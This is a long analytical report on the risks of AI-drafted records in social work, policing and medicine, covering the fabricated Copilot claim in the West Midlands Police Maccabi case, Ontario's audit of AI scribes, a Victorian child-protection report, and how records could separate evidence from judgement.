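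The evidence on wording in medical records also comes from text that people wrote. *Words Matter*, a paper on a training workshop for health staff, describes a 2018 study by Goddu and colleagues in which medical students and junior doctors read an account of a patient with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that can cause severe pain. The researchers assigned the wording at random, and some readers got a version with biased language. Those readers were more likely to view the patient negatively and less likely to recommend opioid painkillers. *When Words Shape Care*, a paper on a similar course for first-year medical students, lists "sickler" as one of the biased terms.

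Both papers also describe an experiment with mental health professionals. Those who read about a "substance abuser" were more likely to judge the patient's character and recommend punitive measures than those who read a more neutral description. The readers in these two studies were closer to the people who use official records, and they were recommending treatment, although for hypothetical patients. If changing a label can have this effect, replacing "fed up with the housing office" with "suicidal ideation" seems likely to have a larger one, because it also changes what the reader believes happened. None of these experiments tested that directly.

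### One source counted three times

By June, three documents in Mr Carr's file mention suicidal ideation: the entry, the referral and the summary. Circular corroboration is the mistake of treating several documents as independent support when they all repeat one source. It is easy to make here, because a reader would naturally feel surer after reading all three documents than after reading one. A calculation with invented figures illustrates how large the mistake can be.

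Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people a council visits are having thoughts of suicide at the time, and that the words "suicidal ideation" appear in the notes of half of those 20 and one in twenty of the other 980. The words then appear in the notes of 10 people who are having such thoughts and 49 who aren't. So if all you know about someone is that the words are in his notes, the probability that he was having thoughts of suicide is 10 out of 59, or about 17%.

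The same calculation is quicker with odds, which compare the number of people for whom something is true with the number for whom it isn't. The odds start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The words are ten times as common in the first group as in the second, so finding them multiplies the odds by 10. The result is 10 to 49, which is again about 17%.

Now suppose somebody copies all 59 entries into referrals, and somebody else copies the referrals into summaries. Each of the 59 people now has three documents that mention suicidal ideation, but still only 10 of them were having such thoughts, so the probability that any given one of them was is still 17%.

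A reader who treats the three documents as independent will multiply the odds by 10 for each one. Two documents would bring the odds to 100 to 49, or about 67%, and three to 1,000 to 49, or about 95%. This would be correct if three people had each assessed Mr Carr without seeing the others' notes, and if a mistake by one did not make a mistake by another more likely. Running two different AI tools on one transcript wouldn't meet that condition, because both would be working from the same six words.

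Hardly anyone does this arithmetic when reading a file, so the 95% does not predict what the panel would believe. But the two figures call for different actions. A 17% chance that a man has been thinking about suicide is a very good reason to ask him. At 95%, the panel may feel no need to ask him and go straight to deciding what to do.

Many later entries fall somewhere between a copy and an independent observation. The colleague who recorded Mr Carr's "disengagement" did observe that he missed an appointment, but she had read the March entry, and it probably affected how she interpreted his absence. If her entry justified doubling the odds, the probability would rise from 17% to about 29%. To judge whether doubling is right, a reader would need to know what she had read before she wrote, and few entries include that.

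The factor of 10 for the first entry may also be too high. If a tool writes "suicidal ideation" whenever someone sounds fed up and the form has a box for risk, the words will be almost as common in the notes of people who aren't suicidal as in the notes of people who are. With a factor of 2, the first entry would raise the probability from 2% to only about 4%. To find a tool's real factor, someone would have to count how often its drafts use the words wrongly.

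### The West Midlands Police case

In October 2025 an AI error got into an official intelligence document in Birmingham. Supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv were due to travel to a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. On 16 October the council's safety advisory group for sports grounds decided that they should not attend, as West Midlands Police had recommended. A week later the force gave the group a written report stating that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. The claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web and write up what it finds.

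The document concerned a group of supporters rather than one person, but it went through many of the same steps as the entry about Mr Carr. Two public inquiries have documented those steps. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the preliminary views of the chief inspector of constabulary, whose inspectors interviewed 20 people and collected about 200 documents. The Home Affairs Committee then held a parliamentary inquiry, reported in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

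The force's main concern was disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. An officer discussed it with Dutch police by video on 1 October. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the officer threw away the handwritten notes after turning them into an email. This is partly why Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said. As with Mr Carr's recording, which was deleted on a schedule, later readers had only a rewritten version and could not check it against the original.

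The force's written account was more dramatic than its oral one. Cooke was satisfied that the force's first oral briefing to the group, on 7 October, was not materially inaccurate, apart from a discrepancy about burned flags. The later report stated that 500 to 600 Maccabi supporters had targeted Muslim communities and thrown innocent members of the public into a river. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one person had gone into a canal, a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group. The report also stated that 5,000 officers had been deployed, but the Dutch police put the number at 1,200.

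Copilot was not responsible for all of this. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, described the figure of 5,000 as a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders said they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a match in Paris, so someone may have confused the two matches. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query, but did not publish which ones. It is therefore unclear whether a person or Copilot changed the man in the canal from a Maccabi supporter to a victim of Maccabi supporters.

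The claims gained authority as they were repeated without their sources. A gold commander, the officer in overall charge of an operation, put some of them in a letter to the group's chair on 10 October. The report of 24 October repeated them with approval from the most senior level of the force. Some of the report's material had never been through the force's own intelligence unit, whose job includes validating such information. The force then based its media messages on the report, and senior officers repeated claims from it to Parliament. Anyone who came across the same account in a letter, a report, an interview and evidence to a parliamentary committee could easily have mistaken these for four independent sources.

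The origin of the West Ham claim got lost as well. On 1 December Guildford, the head of the force, told the committee that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January, less than three months after the report was presented, he said that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He wrote to correct this on 12 January. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence.

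It is harder to say how much the AI errors contributed to the ban. The order of events helps.

| Date in 2025 | What the force gave the safety group | AI material |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | An oral briefing | None reported |
| 10 October | A letter explaining why it preferred no away supporters | Some claims about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | A second oral briefing, after which the group decided on the ban | The briefing did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies |
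| 24 October | A written report, for a fresh consideration of the decision | The West Ham match and some claims about Amsterdam |

The West Ham match cannot have persuaded the group on 16 October, because it first appeared in the later report. It could have helped keep the ban in place on 24 October, but the sentence Cooke quotes gives only the opponent, competition and date, with no mention of trouble. It was probably the least influential error in the document, although it was the one that exposed the use of AI.

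The claims about Amsterdam matter more. Some of the AI material was in the letter of 10 October, before the decision, and the force's assessment of Amsterdam tipped it towards recommending a ban. But the chair had asked for that letter because the force already preferred to have no away supporters. This suggests that the AI search supported a view officers had largely formed, though the published accounts do not give the date of the search. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the force's assessment, and the committee agreed.

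There were other grounds for concern about the match. In early September, police had received high-confidence intelligence about tension in Birmingham, including calls for local people to "arm themselves". Legia Warsaw supporters had caused serious disorder at Aston Villa in 2023. The disorder in Amsterdam was real, and Dutch police confirmed telling the force that they would never want Maccabi to play there again, although they said this was because of both the supporters and local people. Cooke accepted that the match was high-risk. These grounds make it quite likely that the force would have recommended a ban without Copilot, though they don't establish that a ban was the right response.

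The dates are also hard to reconcile with a later statement by the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales. In August 2026 it said the briefing of 24 October had "underpinned the decision" to ban the supporters. The briefing could have underpinned the decision to keep the ban, but not the original decision. The IOPC is investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, but disciplinary proceedings may not follow. The force says it no longer allows AI in similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

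The West Ham error was unusually easy to expose because football results are public, the report leaked to the press, and the Sunday Times could ask the Dutch police about Amsterdam. Mr Carr's file is confidential, so no journalist is likely to read it, and he may never learn that it contains the words "suicidal ideation". Even if he did, he would have no public record to use as evidence against them.

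## Deciding what a model may write about a person

The council could have kept "suicidal ideation" out of Mr Carr's file by deciding, before anyone visited him, that its note-taking tool may report what people say but not describe their mental health. An organisation that buys a tool and accepts the standard template also makes this kind of decision, perhaps without anyone there noticing.

### Four permitted uses

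| What the model may write | How Mr Carr's remark might reach his file |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "Fed up about the repair. ?low mood, ask next time" (the social worker's own note) |
| A transcript | "I can't go on like this." |
| A summary of what people said | Mr Carr said that he couldn't go on like this. He had been talking about his calls to the housing office. |
| A draft assessment | Risk to self: moderate. Mr Carr expressed suicidal ideation. |

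If no model may write about people, every note comes from someone who was at the visit and can explain what she meant. But busy people who write from memory make mistakes and leave things out. A ban is also hard to enforce, because staff can easily open a free chatbot in a browser. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that between April and August 2025, 94% of government staff's use of popular chatbot sites went to chatbots other than Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only one approved for them. That figure covers office work of every kind, but it suggests that announcing a rule doesn't achieve much by itself.

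A transcript keeps Mr Carr's own words, with the question about the phone number straight after them, so a reader can see what he was talking about. It can still contain misheard words or put a remark under the wrong name, and it leaves out gestures. Its main drawback is length, since an hour of ordinary talk comes to roughly 9,000 words. Most of them are no use to the next colleague, so somebody still has to write a usable note. The transcript will also include some private things that Mr Carr mentioned in passing and wouldn't want on file.

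A summary is short enough for people to read. If the model may write only observations and reported statements, every sentence should correspond to a passage in the recording, and a checker can look for it. The summary can still leave things out, name the wrong speaker, reverse a meaning, as with the lost "no" before "threats", or turn everyday remarks into clinical terms. Telling the model to report only what people said should reduce this rewording but won't end it. The council should also take headings such as "Risk to self" out of the model's template and leave them for the social worker.

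A draft assessment helps the most, because working out what to conclude is often the slow part. It may also include something the social worker had overlooked, such as the effect of damp on a tenant with asthma. But it can have all the faults of a summary, and it adds conclusions that may be impossible to check against the recording. The social worker also starts from the model's answer, so she may accept a "moderate" risk that she would never have written herself, and nobody can tell later whether she thought about it.

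In a milder version, the model lists what the conversation didn't cover and leaves the conclusions to her. In Mr Carr's case, "Nobody asked about suicide" would have been the most useful sentence in the draft.

### A court report in Victoria

Staff who use AI for help with wording can end up having it draft their assessment without meaning to. In about September 2023, a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges relating to sexual offences, though not against the child. The worker later said they used ChatGPT to save time and make their work look more professional, for instance by turning bullet points into full paragraphs. But the report had to contain the worker's own assessment of the risk to the child, and turning separate points into a paragraph requires connecting them, which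 can be part of that assessment.

The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) describes a report, written with ChatGPT, that called a doll an age-appropriate toy and counted it among the parents' strengths. An earlier passage in the same report stated that the father had used the doll for sexual purposes. The worker, who claimed to check and edit ChatGPT's output, missed the contradiction, and so did the team manager who signed the report off.

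About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the odd language and the poor risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The court had already removed the child from the parents' care under interim orders, and the investigators concluded that the errors had not changed any decision.

The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year, and found 100 with signs that someone might have used ChatGPT. The signs included American spelling and gushing praise, such as a parent's "unwavering dedication". These were only suspected uses, because the reviewers often couldn't tell whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from the unit's generally poor practice, and they sometimes disagreed with each other. Their difficulty suggests that some of the unit's own writing was poor enough to be mistaken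 for ChatGPT's. The reviewers judged that none of the other cases had the same potential effect on the assessment of risk.

The deputy commissioner ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026, concluding that policy and guidance alone could not manage the risk. The department may apply to change the order if it can show better controls. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the department's staff, had opened the ChatGPT site in the second half of 2023. When the chief information officer asked them for examples of how they used it, ten replied. The department accepted that it had breached two privacy principles, but called the case isolated and said that use of generative AI was not prolific. Ten replies were too few for it to know that.

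### The case for using a model

None of this shows that staff would do better without AI. A social worker who takes notes by hand spends part of the visit looking at her notebook. If the visit is recorded, she can look at Mr Carr, notice that he is limping and ask about it. He can probably also tell that she is listening, as people usually can when they are telling a stranger something humiliating.

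A social worker who writes two assessments a week would have five more hours for visits if she saved as much time as staff did in the Swindon pilot. Her colleagues would also see her notes sooner. If she writes up Tuesday's visit on Friday, a colleague who calls on Thursday finds nothing about it in the file, which is a bigger omission than any summary is likely to contain.

The notes may also be fuller. A tired social worker may write "discussed repairs" and leave out the four phone calls, though Mr Carr will need a record of them if he complains about the housing office. If she misremembers what he said, there is normally no recording to show it. A council that starts recording visits gives him evidence of what he said. I think this is the best argument for the tools, but it holds only if the council keeps the recording long enough for him to use it.

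Similar arguments apply to the police. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence* supports using AI for time-consuming tasks such as note-taking, form-filling and transcribing witness statements. Better drafts might also mean that sergeants send fewer reports back for correction. Direct comparisons with human writing are rare, but the Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that AI-generated witness statements were on average less readable than those officers wrote, and that some inaccurate content appeared in the first phase. The developers are working on a second version.

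### How much time the tools save

The strongest test of time savings in policing was a randomised trial of Axon's Draft One in Manchester, New Hampshire, reported in *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024). The researchers assigned 42 patrol officers to use the tool and 43 to write reports as usual, and registered their method of analysis before collecting the data. Across 755 reports, they found no statistically significant difference in the time the two groups spent writing. Axon had publicised an officer's claim that his agency's officers spent 82% less time on reports.

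The trial's result is too imprecise to show that AI saved no time. In the main analysis, reports in the AI group took about 30 minutes less on average, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 107 minutes less to 48 minutes more. The interval is probably this wide because the trial counted every minute from when an officer opened a report to when he submitted it. A report left open over a shift change would look extremely slow, and a few such reports can make the average much less precise.

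A second analysis used a logarithmic scale, which gives extreme values less influence. It found a difference of about 2%, with a margin from roughly 20% less time to 20% more. A typical report took about 43 minutes, so the results are compatible with a saving of eight minutes, but not with one anywhere near 82%.

Adams and colleagues point out that the narrative is only part of a police report. Officers also enter details of each witness, suspect and piece of evidence separately, and many already use stock text for common offences. The officers in the trial were new to the tool and had watched a 17-minute training video, so practice might help, as might a newer version. The trial did not measure the reports' accuracy. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also found no significant time savings in a three-month trial and decided not to go ahead for now, according to Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage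 police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (2024).

In medicine, a 2026 study of clinical scribes found modest time savings. Social work assessments contain more prose than police reports, so a larger saving is plausible. But Swindon's figure comes from a pilot that ministers chose to publicise, and other councils shouldn't count on matching it. They should also subtract the time staff spend checking. If a tool saves ten minutes of writing but needs ten minutes of checking, it saves no time overall, and staff who report saving ten minutes may not be checking.

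### The Ontario audit

Ontario tested AI medical scribes for accuracy and then gave the results very little weight. The province's health ministry started a programme to help doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists use these tools, and Supply Ontario, the procurement agency, drew up an optional list of approved vendors for them to buy from. During the selection, the agency gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the notes that the software produced. In May 2026 the auditor general, Shelley Spence, reported that they had found errors in the notes from all 20 approved products.

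| Fault in the notes | Approved products, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented information or additions to the treatment plan | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Key details about mental health missing in at least one test | 17 |
| Mental health issues, or key details about them, missing in both tests | 6 |

The inventions included blood tests and referrals for therapy that nobody in the recordings had mentioned. Some notes contained the phrase "no masses found", although nobody had discussed masses. A doctor who read that phrase later would assume a colleague had checked the patient for lumps, and might not check herself.

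These are counts of products, so they don't show how often any one product goes wrong. A tool that made one mistake counts the same as a tool that made several of the same kind. Two consultations are also too few to rank the vendors, and no doctors wrote up the same recordings for comparison. On the other hand, the conditions favoured the vendors, who generated the notes out of the evaluators' sight. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and sent in the best version.

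Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points in the scoring, or about 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. A vendor needed 371 points overall, with no minimum on any criterion, so it could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. The 4% slightly understates accuracy's weight, because another 9% went to clinical format, which included transcribing several speakers. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had.

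Spence recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security and bias. Supply Ontario refused, arguing that the scored criteria and the mandatory requirements together already gave them enough weight. This is a weak defence, because vendors passed the mandatory stage by declaring that they complied. Supply Ontario did agree to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations. It also promised to work with vendors to determine whether compulsory confirmation by the doctor was feasible.

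The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that practitioners will always review the notes before a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Review is more likely to catch some errors than others. A doctor who has just prescribed a drug has a good chance of spotting the wrong name, but she is less likely to notice a missing remark about the patient's mood, because nothing on the page shows that it was left out.

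The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the inaccuracies manageable if purchasers are disciplined and people review the notes. It reports that the government says it has acted on some of the recommendations. Doctors who use AI scribes argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that the most significant finding was the agency's reliance on unverified claims from vendors. They are probably right, because a vendor can fix a wrong drug name in the next version, but a purchaser who doesn't verify the vendor's claims won't know whether it has.

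### Where prosecutors and police bodies drew the line

In September 2024 the prosecuting attorney's office in King County, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept report narratives produced with the help of AI. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025) identifies it as the first American prosecutors' office to announce such a policy. Daniel Clark, a senior prosecutor there, explained the decision in a memo, reproduced in full in FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*. He acknowledged that police were short-staffed and that reports take up much of their time.

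Clark was mainly concerned about what happens to the officer in court. One otherwise excellent report had mentioned an officer who was never at the scene, and Clark thought officers working to a deadline would easily miss such errors. An officer who missed one would have certified a false report under penalty of perjury, and couldn't show that the software had made the mistake because Draft One kept no copy of its original draft. Laws requiring police to keep drafts would help that officer, but they wouldn't make the error less likely to harm a defendant.

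The refusal also doesn't cover every police report. Seattle's police oversight office looked into an allegation that an employee had used AI to write emails and a type of internal report associated with the use of force. It decided that the prosecutors' statement did not apply because this was not a criminal case. Yet an unsupported phrase such as "he became aggressive" could do the most damage in a report on the use of force.

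Patrick Griffin, Connecticut's chief state's attorney, imposed a moratorium on using AI "to draft, author and/or narrate criminal reports" while users test the software and identify its flaws, according to Government Technology. The state's police chiefs' association and the State Police support him. In remarks that the state published, Griffin named misidentified speakers as one of the biggest risks, because someone could go to prison for another person's words. The speaker errors that Mustafa and Husain measured on British police video suggest that his concern is justified. Legislative proposals made no progress in 2026.

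Police forces in England and Wales have been told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements, according to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*. Alex Murray, who heads the national centre PoliceAI, wants forces to have the systems properly assessed first. PoliceAI opened in June 2026 with £75 million over three years to develop and spread AI in policing, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026).

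The same centre planned to open a "Copilot Centre of Excellence" in autumn 2026, according to the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026). Promoting a tool for some work while pausing it for other work is consistent, but the choice of which work to pause needs care. Copilot's West Ham error was in an intelligence report, so a pause limited to court statements would not have prevented it.

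A California law of September 2026 applies at a later stage, to firing decisions that AI makes alone. Such a rule doesn't help someone whose manager fires him after reading an AI-written note that he was rude to customers, because the manager made the decision. Nor would it have helped Mr Carr, because the panel that refused him a dry flat consisted entirely of people.

### Choosing for each kind of document

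Most of these limits apply to a whole type of document or decision. An organisation that writes its own rules can be more exact. For example, it can let a model record the four phone calls but not write the risk section of the same note. Four questions help to decide where a model may write. How much harm could an error do? Will the source material survive long enough for someone to check? Can the person see and answer the statement before anyone acts on it? How good are the notes staff write now? The table suggests limits based on the first three questions.

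| Document | Harm if wrong | Source material | Can the person answer? | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of a team meeting | Usually low | A recording, and everyone who attended | Yes, if everyone gets a copy | Summary and list of actions |
| Note of the visit to Mr Carr | High for the risk section, lower for the repair | A recording, for 30 days | Yes, if the council sends him the note | Summary, with all conclusions left to the social worker |
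| Police report on a shoplifting arrest | High | Body-camera footage | Often only after a prosecutor has relied on it | Transcript |
| Court report on a young child | Very high | Notes of many conversations, few of them recorded | No | No model for the assessment |

The fourth question can change these answers. If a council's notes are three weeks late and half of them consist of "visit completed, no concerns", a summary that someone has checked would be an improvement even in fairly serious cases. A police force whose officers already write clear, prompt reports has less to gain, and the evidence from Manchester suggests it may not save time. Few organisations know how accurate their notes are, because nobody has compared them with a recording.

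The line between a summary and an assessment is blurred, as in sentence 4, but a rule about particular words can help. The council could require that a draft contain no diagnosis, motive, level of risk or criminal offence unless somebody in the conversation used the word. A simple search can flag drafts that break this rule. It would have flagged "suicidal", but it wouldn't detect that a chest infection had been left out or that a woman had been wrongly described as independent.

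### A test before buying

A charity with ten staff can't run a procurement on Ontario's scale, but it can avoid that test's main weaknesses in two or three days.

1. Write six short conversations like those that staff really have, about invented people. Include a remark like Mr Carr's, a "no" that matters, two people who interrupt each other, and a form heading that nobody discusses. If medicines come up in the work, include one that sounds like another.
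2. Act them out in an ordinary room with a television on, using the phones that staff carry. At least one speaker should have an accent or a speech difficulty that is common among the charity's clients.
3. Run the tool on the premises, with the template that staff would use. Process each recording five times, because the output can vary, which gives 30 notes.
4. Ask two colleagues to take part in or listen to each conversation once, and to write it up by hand that evening.
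5. Put all the notes in the same format and give them to someone who had no part in choosing the product. She marks each statement against the recording and lists what is missing, without knowing who or what wrote it.
6. Time everything, including corrections.

The charity should decide beforehand which errors would rule the product out. A single invented risk, diagnosis or allegation seems a reasonable threshold for a tool that will write about vulnerable people. If the handwritten notes contain such errors too, the charity may still have a reason to buy the tool for summaries.

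Thirty notes can show that a tool is bad, but a clean result doesn't prove that it's good. If a product made a serious error in one note in 20, and the errors were independent, it would still produce 30 notes without a serious error about a fifth of the time. The real chance is probably higher, because the 30 notes come from only six conversations. A clean result is therefore a reason to start a small trial in low-risk work. If the tool records "I can't go on like this" as suicidal ideation in three runs out of five, the charity has learned enough to rule it out for anything about risk. The charity should keep the recordings whatever the result, because the vendor will eventually change the model and the test will need to be run again.

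## Writing an entry that shows its sources and its author

A council that lets its tool summarise visits still has to decide what a finished entry should look like. The draft about Mr Carr used the same tone for all five sentences, so readers had to work out which were judgements and who had made them. An entry can make this clear by separating judgements from evidence and putting a person's name beside each judgement.

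### The note about Mr Carr, rewritten

The tool's draft read as follows:

> Visited Mr Carr at home on 3 March. There is black mould on the bedroom wall. Mr Carr said that he had rung the housing office four times since January and that nobody had come. Mr Carr expressed suicidal ideation. The condition of the flat is affecting his wellbeing.

Suppose the social worker, Helen Ross, rewrites it that afternoon instead of pasting it in. The times are minutes and seconds into the recording.

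| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observations | Visited Mr Carr at home on 3 March. Black mould along the outside wall of the bedroom (I saw it and remarked on it, 04:10). |
| Reported statements | He said he had rung the housing office four times since January and nobody had come (05:32). He then said, "I can't go on like this" (05:47). I asked which number he had been ringing, and we talked about the repair until I left. |
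| Not discussed | Suicide and self-harm. I didn't ask what he meant at 05:47. |
| Conclusion | The state of the flat and the wait for a repair are affecting his wellbeing. |
| Grounds | The mould, and what he said at 05:32 and 05:47. |
| His own account | Not yet asked. |
| Other explanations | His back pain may be wearing him down. The remark may have been about the phone queue and nothing else, or he may be having thoughts of suicide. |
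| Confidence | Fairly high that the flat is part of the problem. I know too little to judge the risk of suicide. |
| Owner | Helen Ross, social worker. The tool drafted the observations and reported statements, and I corrected them. I wrote the rest. |
| Next step and review | I will ring him today to ask what he meant. I will review the conclusion by 31 March. |

The entry now gives Mr Carr's own words and the question that followed them, instead of "expressed suicidal ideation". If Ross had just deleted the sentence, the next visitor would know nothing about a remark that may have been a warning. The line headed "Not discussed" keeps later readers from assuming that somebody asked him about suicide.

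A colleague can use the times to find the remark in a few seconds and hear the tone of voice, which a summary loses. But a link shows only that somebody said the words. The tool could also have linked "expressed suicidal ideation" to 05:47, which would have made the sentence look better sourced without adding any evidence for it. The conclusion therefore has its own line for grounds, where a reader can judge whether the evidence is enough.

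The links will also stop working when the tool deletes the recording after 30 days. For as long as the council relies on a conclusion, it could keep the minute or so of recording around each remark that supports it. That would mean storing a clip of a man at a low moment, so it makes sense only where somebody may act on what Ross concluded.

The "His own account" field is for what Mr Carr says about the conclusion, which may differ from anything he said during the visit. He might tell Ross that the damp is a nuisance but that he is miserable because his brother has died. She could then change her conclusion, or keep it and record that he disagrees. For now the field shows that nobody has asked him, which is more useful to the next reader than a blank.

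Ross lists other explanations only if they would change what someone does next. For example, if the man's back is the cause, he needs a doctor more than a plasterer. She also rates her confidence separately for the flat and for suicide, because a single rating would hide that she is fairly sure about one and knows almost nothing about the other.

The owner has to be a person because someone must be able to explain the conclusion and withdraw it. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for police chiefs in Massachusetts, made a similar point about officers who have to defend AI-assisted reports in court. "The language model was not there, only the officer was," he told a conference, according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* If Ross leaves the council, her manager should give the conclusion to someone else, who can decide whether to stand by it.

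The review date matters because a conclusion about a damp flat can easily stay on record after the damp is gone. If nobody has reviewed the conclusion by 31 March, the case system should mark it as overdue wherever it appears.

The rewritten entry is several times as long as the draft, and a social worker with four visits a day won't fill in ten fields for each. Most notes need only the observations and reported statements. The other fields are for conclusions that might affect someone's care, housing or liberty. Even for those conclusions, staff may start typing "none" under "Other explanations" to get to the next screen. The council should also prevent the tool from filling in these fields.

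Entries must also keep their layout when they are copied. When a colleague refers Mr Carr to the housing team, the system should copy the conclusion together with its owner, date and confidence. The housing officer would then read "Helen Ross concluded on 3 March", and anyone who later found the same words in three documents would know that they all came from her.

### Existing rules on facts and judgements

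Article 7 of the European Union's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 already requires member states to make police and prosecutors distinguish, as far as possible, personal data based on facts from personal data based on personal assessments. An authority that sends data to another must also, as far as possible, include what the recipient needs to judge how accurate, complete, reliable and current the data are. Section 38 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 imposes nearly the same duties.

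Under these rules, a police force that passed on "Mr Carr expressed suicidal ideation" should mark it as an assessment. But the rules don't specify how to mark an assessment or require anyone's name beside it. They also have only two categories, so it isn't obvious where a reported statement belongs. The directive's preamble helps a little by explaining that accuracy, particularly in court proceedings, concerns whether somebody made a statement, not whether it was true.

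A sentence from a language model isn't a fact, and it isn't a personal assessment either if no person assessed anything. A police force could treat it as the assessment of the officer who signed it, but she may never have made that judgement. These rules also don't cover Ross, because her visit has nothing to do with law enforcement. The general data protection rules that apply to her council require accuracy but don't require it to separate facts from assessments. Under the UK regulator's guidance, though, records should make clear when something is an opinion.

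American intelligence agencies have more detailed standards. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in its current form in 2015, requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. They must also describe how good their sources are, explain what they are unsure about and consider alternatives. Ross's fields for grounds, other explanations and confidence cover much the same points for a single home visit.

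The directive assigns a percentage range to each term for likelihood. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, for example, and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. This stops two analysts from using the same term for different likelihoods, but it could mislead a reader of Mr Carr's file. On the invented figures used earlier, the words "suicidal ideation" in a note implied a 17% chance that he was having such thoughts. An analyst would have to call that "very unlikely", and a busy reader might then do nothing. Where a mistake could lead to a death, the entry needs to give the next step as well as the odds.

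A more serious weakness is that one writer's judgement can become the next writer's information. An analyst who had only the March entry could list "expressed suicidal ideation" as underlying information and put her own view in a separate paragraph. She would have followed the form of the directive while presenting the error as evidence. To prevent this, she would have to trace the sentence back to the recording, or at least to somebody who was at the visit.

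British police grade intelligence with a system called 3x5x2. An officer rates the source as reliable, untested or not reliable, then chooses one of five grades for how the source knows the information, from "known directly" to "suspected to be false". The last part of the grade controls who may see the information. If the officers in the West Midlands Police case had graded the West Ham claim honestly, they would have had to ask what the source was, and Copilot could hardly have rated better than "untested".

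The system works less well for conclusions. Mr Carr is a reliable source on his own feelings and knows them directly, so his remark would get the top grade on both scales. If an officer attached that grade to "expressed suicidal ideation", readers would think it applied to the conclusion, when it measures only how good a witness Mr Carr is. The system also has a grade for corroborated second-hand information, which an officer could easily give to a claim repeated in three documents that had copied it from each other.

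None of these rules deals with who chose the words, because when officials wrote them a person nearly always had.

### What California and Utah require

California and Utah have passed laws on AI-written police reports. California's SB 524 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*) is stricter on authorship. Utah's SB 180 (Utah Legislature, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) covers more kinds of document and took effect in May 2025.

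| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Official police reports that AI drafts from camera footage or an officer's dictation | Any police report or other law enforcement record written partly or wholly with generative AI |
| Notice to readers | A fixed sentence and the name of every AI program used, on each page or within the text | A disclaimer, with no set wording |
| Signature | The officer verifies having reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct | The author certifies having read and reviewed it for accuracy |
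| First AI draft | The agency keeps it for as long as it keeps the report | No requirement |
| Audit trail | Who used the AI, and which footage they used | No requirement |

California's law fixes the wording of its notice: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The enacted text allows the notice to appear once in the body of the report, so a reader who receives only page 4 may not see it. It requires agencies to keep only the first draft, the name of the person who used the AI, and the footage. Many people believe it requires more, and LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), a law firm's note to its clients, advises that agencies must keep all drafts and record who made edits.

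The audit trail has to identify the footage for as long as the report exists, but the law doesn't require the agency to keep the footage for that long. The law also doesn't require a link from a sentence in the report to a moment in the recording. An auditor checking one sentence might therefore have to watch an entire 50-minute video, or find that the agency had deleted it.

California's definition of AI covers systems that write narratives from camera recordings or dictated reports. It might not cover an officer who typed three facts into an ordinary chatbot and asked for a narrative, even though the model would have to make up more of the details. Utah's law would cover her, but would not require her to keep what the chatbot wrote. Neither law bars a report from court if the label is missing.

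*Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, from the Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín, claims that the California law he wrote improves accuracy as well as transparency. The law may improve accuracy indirectly, if officers read reports more carefully before they swear that the facts are true. But it doesn't require anyone to compare a report with the recording.

### What Draft One keeps

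Draft One used to make California's rule on first drafts impossible to follow. The draft disappeared as soon as the officer pasted it into a report and closed the window, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that wants police to stop using such tools. An Axon product manager told a discussion panel that this was deliberate because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and lawyers. The company's public defence, reported in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, is that police have never had to save interim versions of a report.

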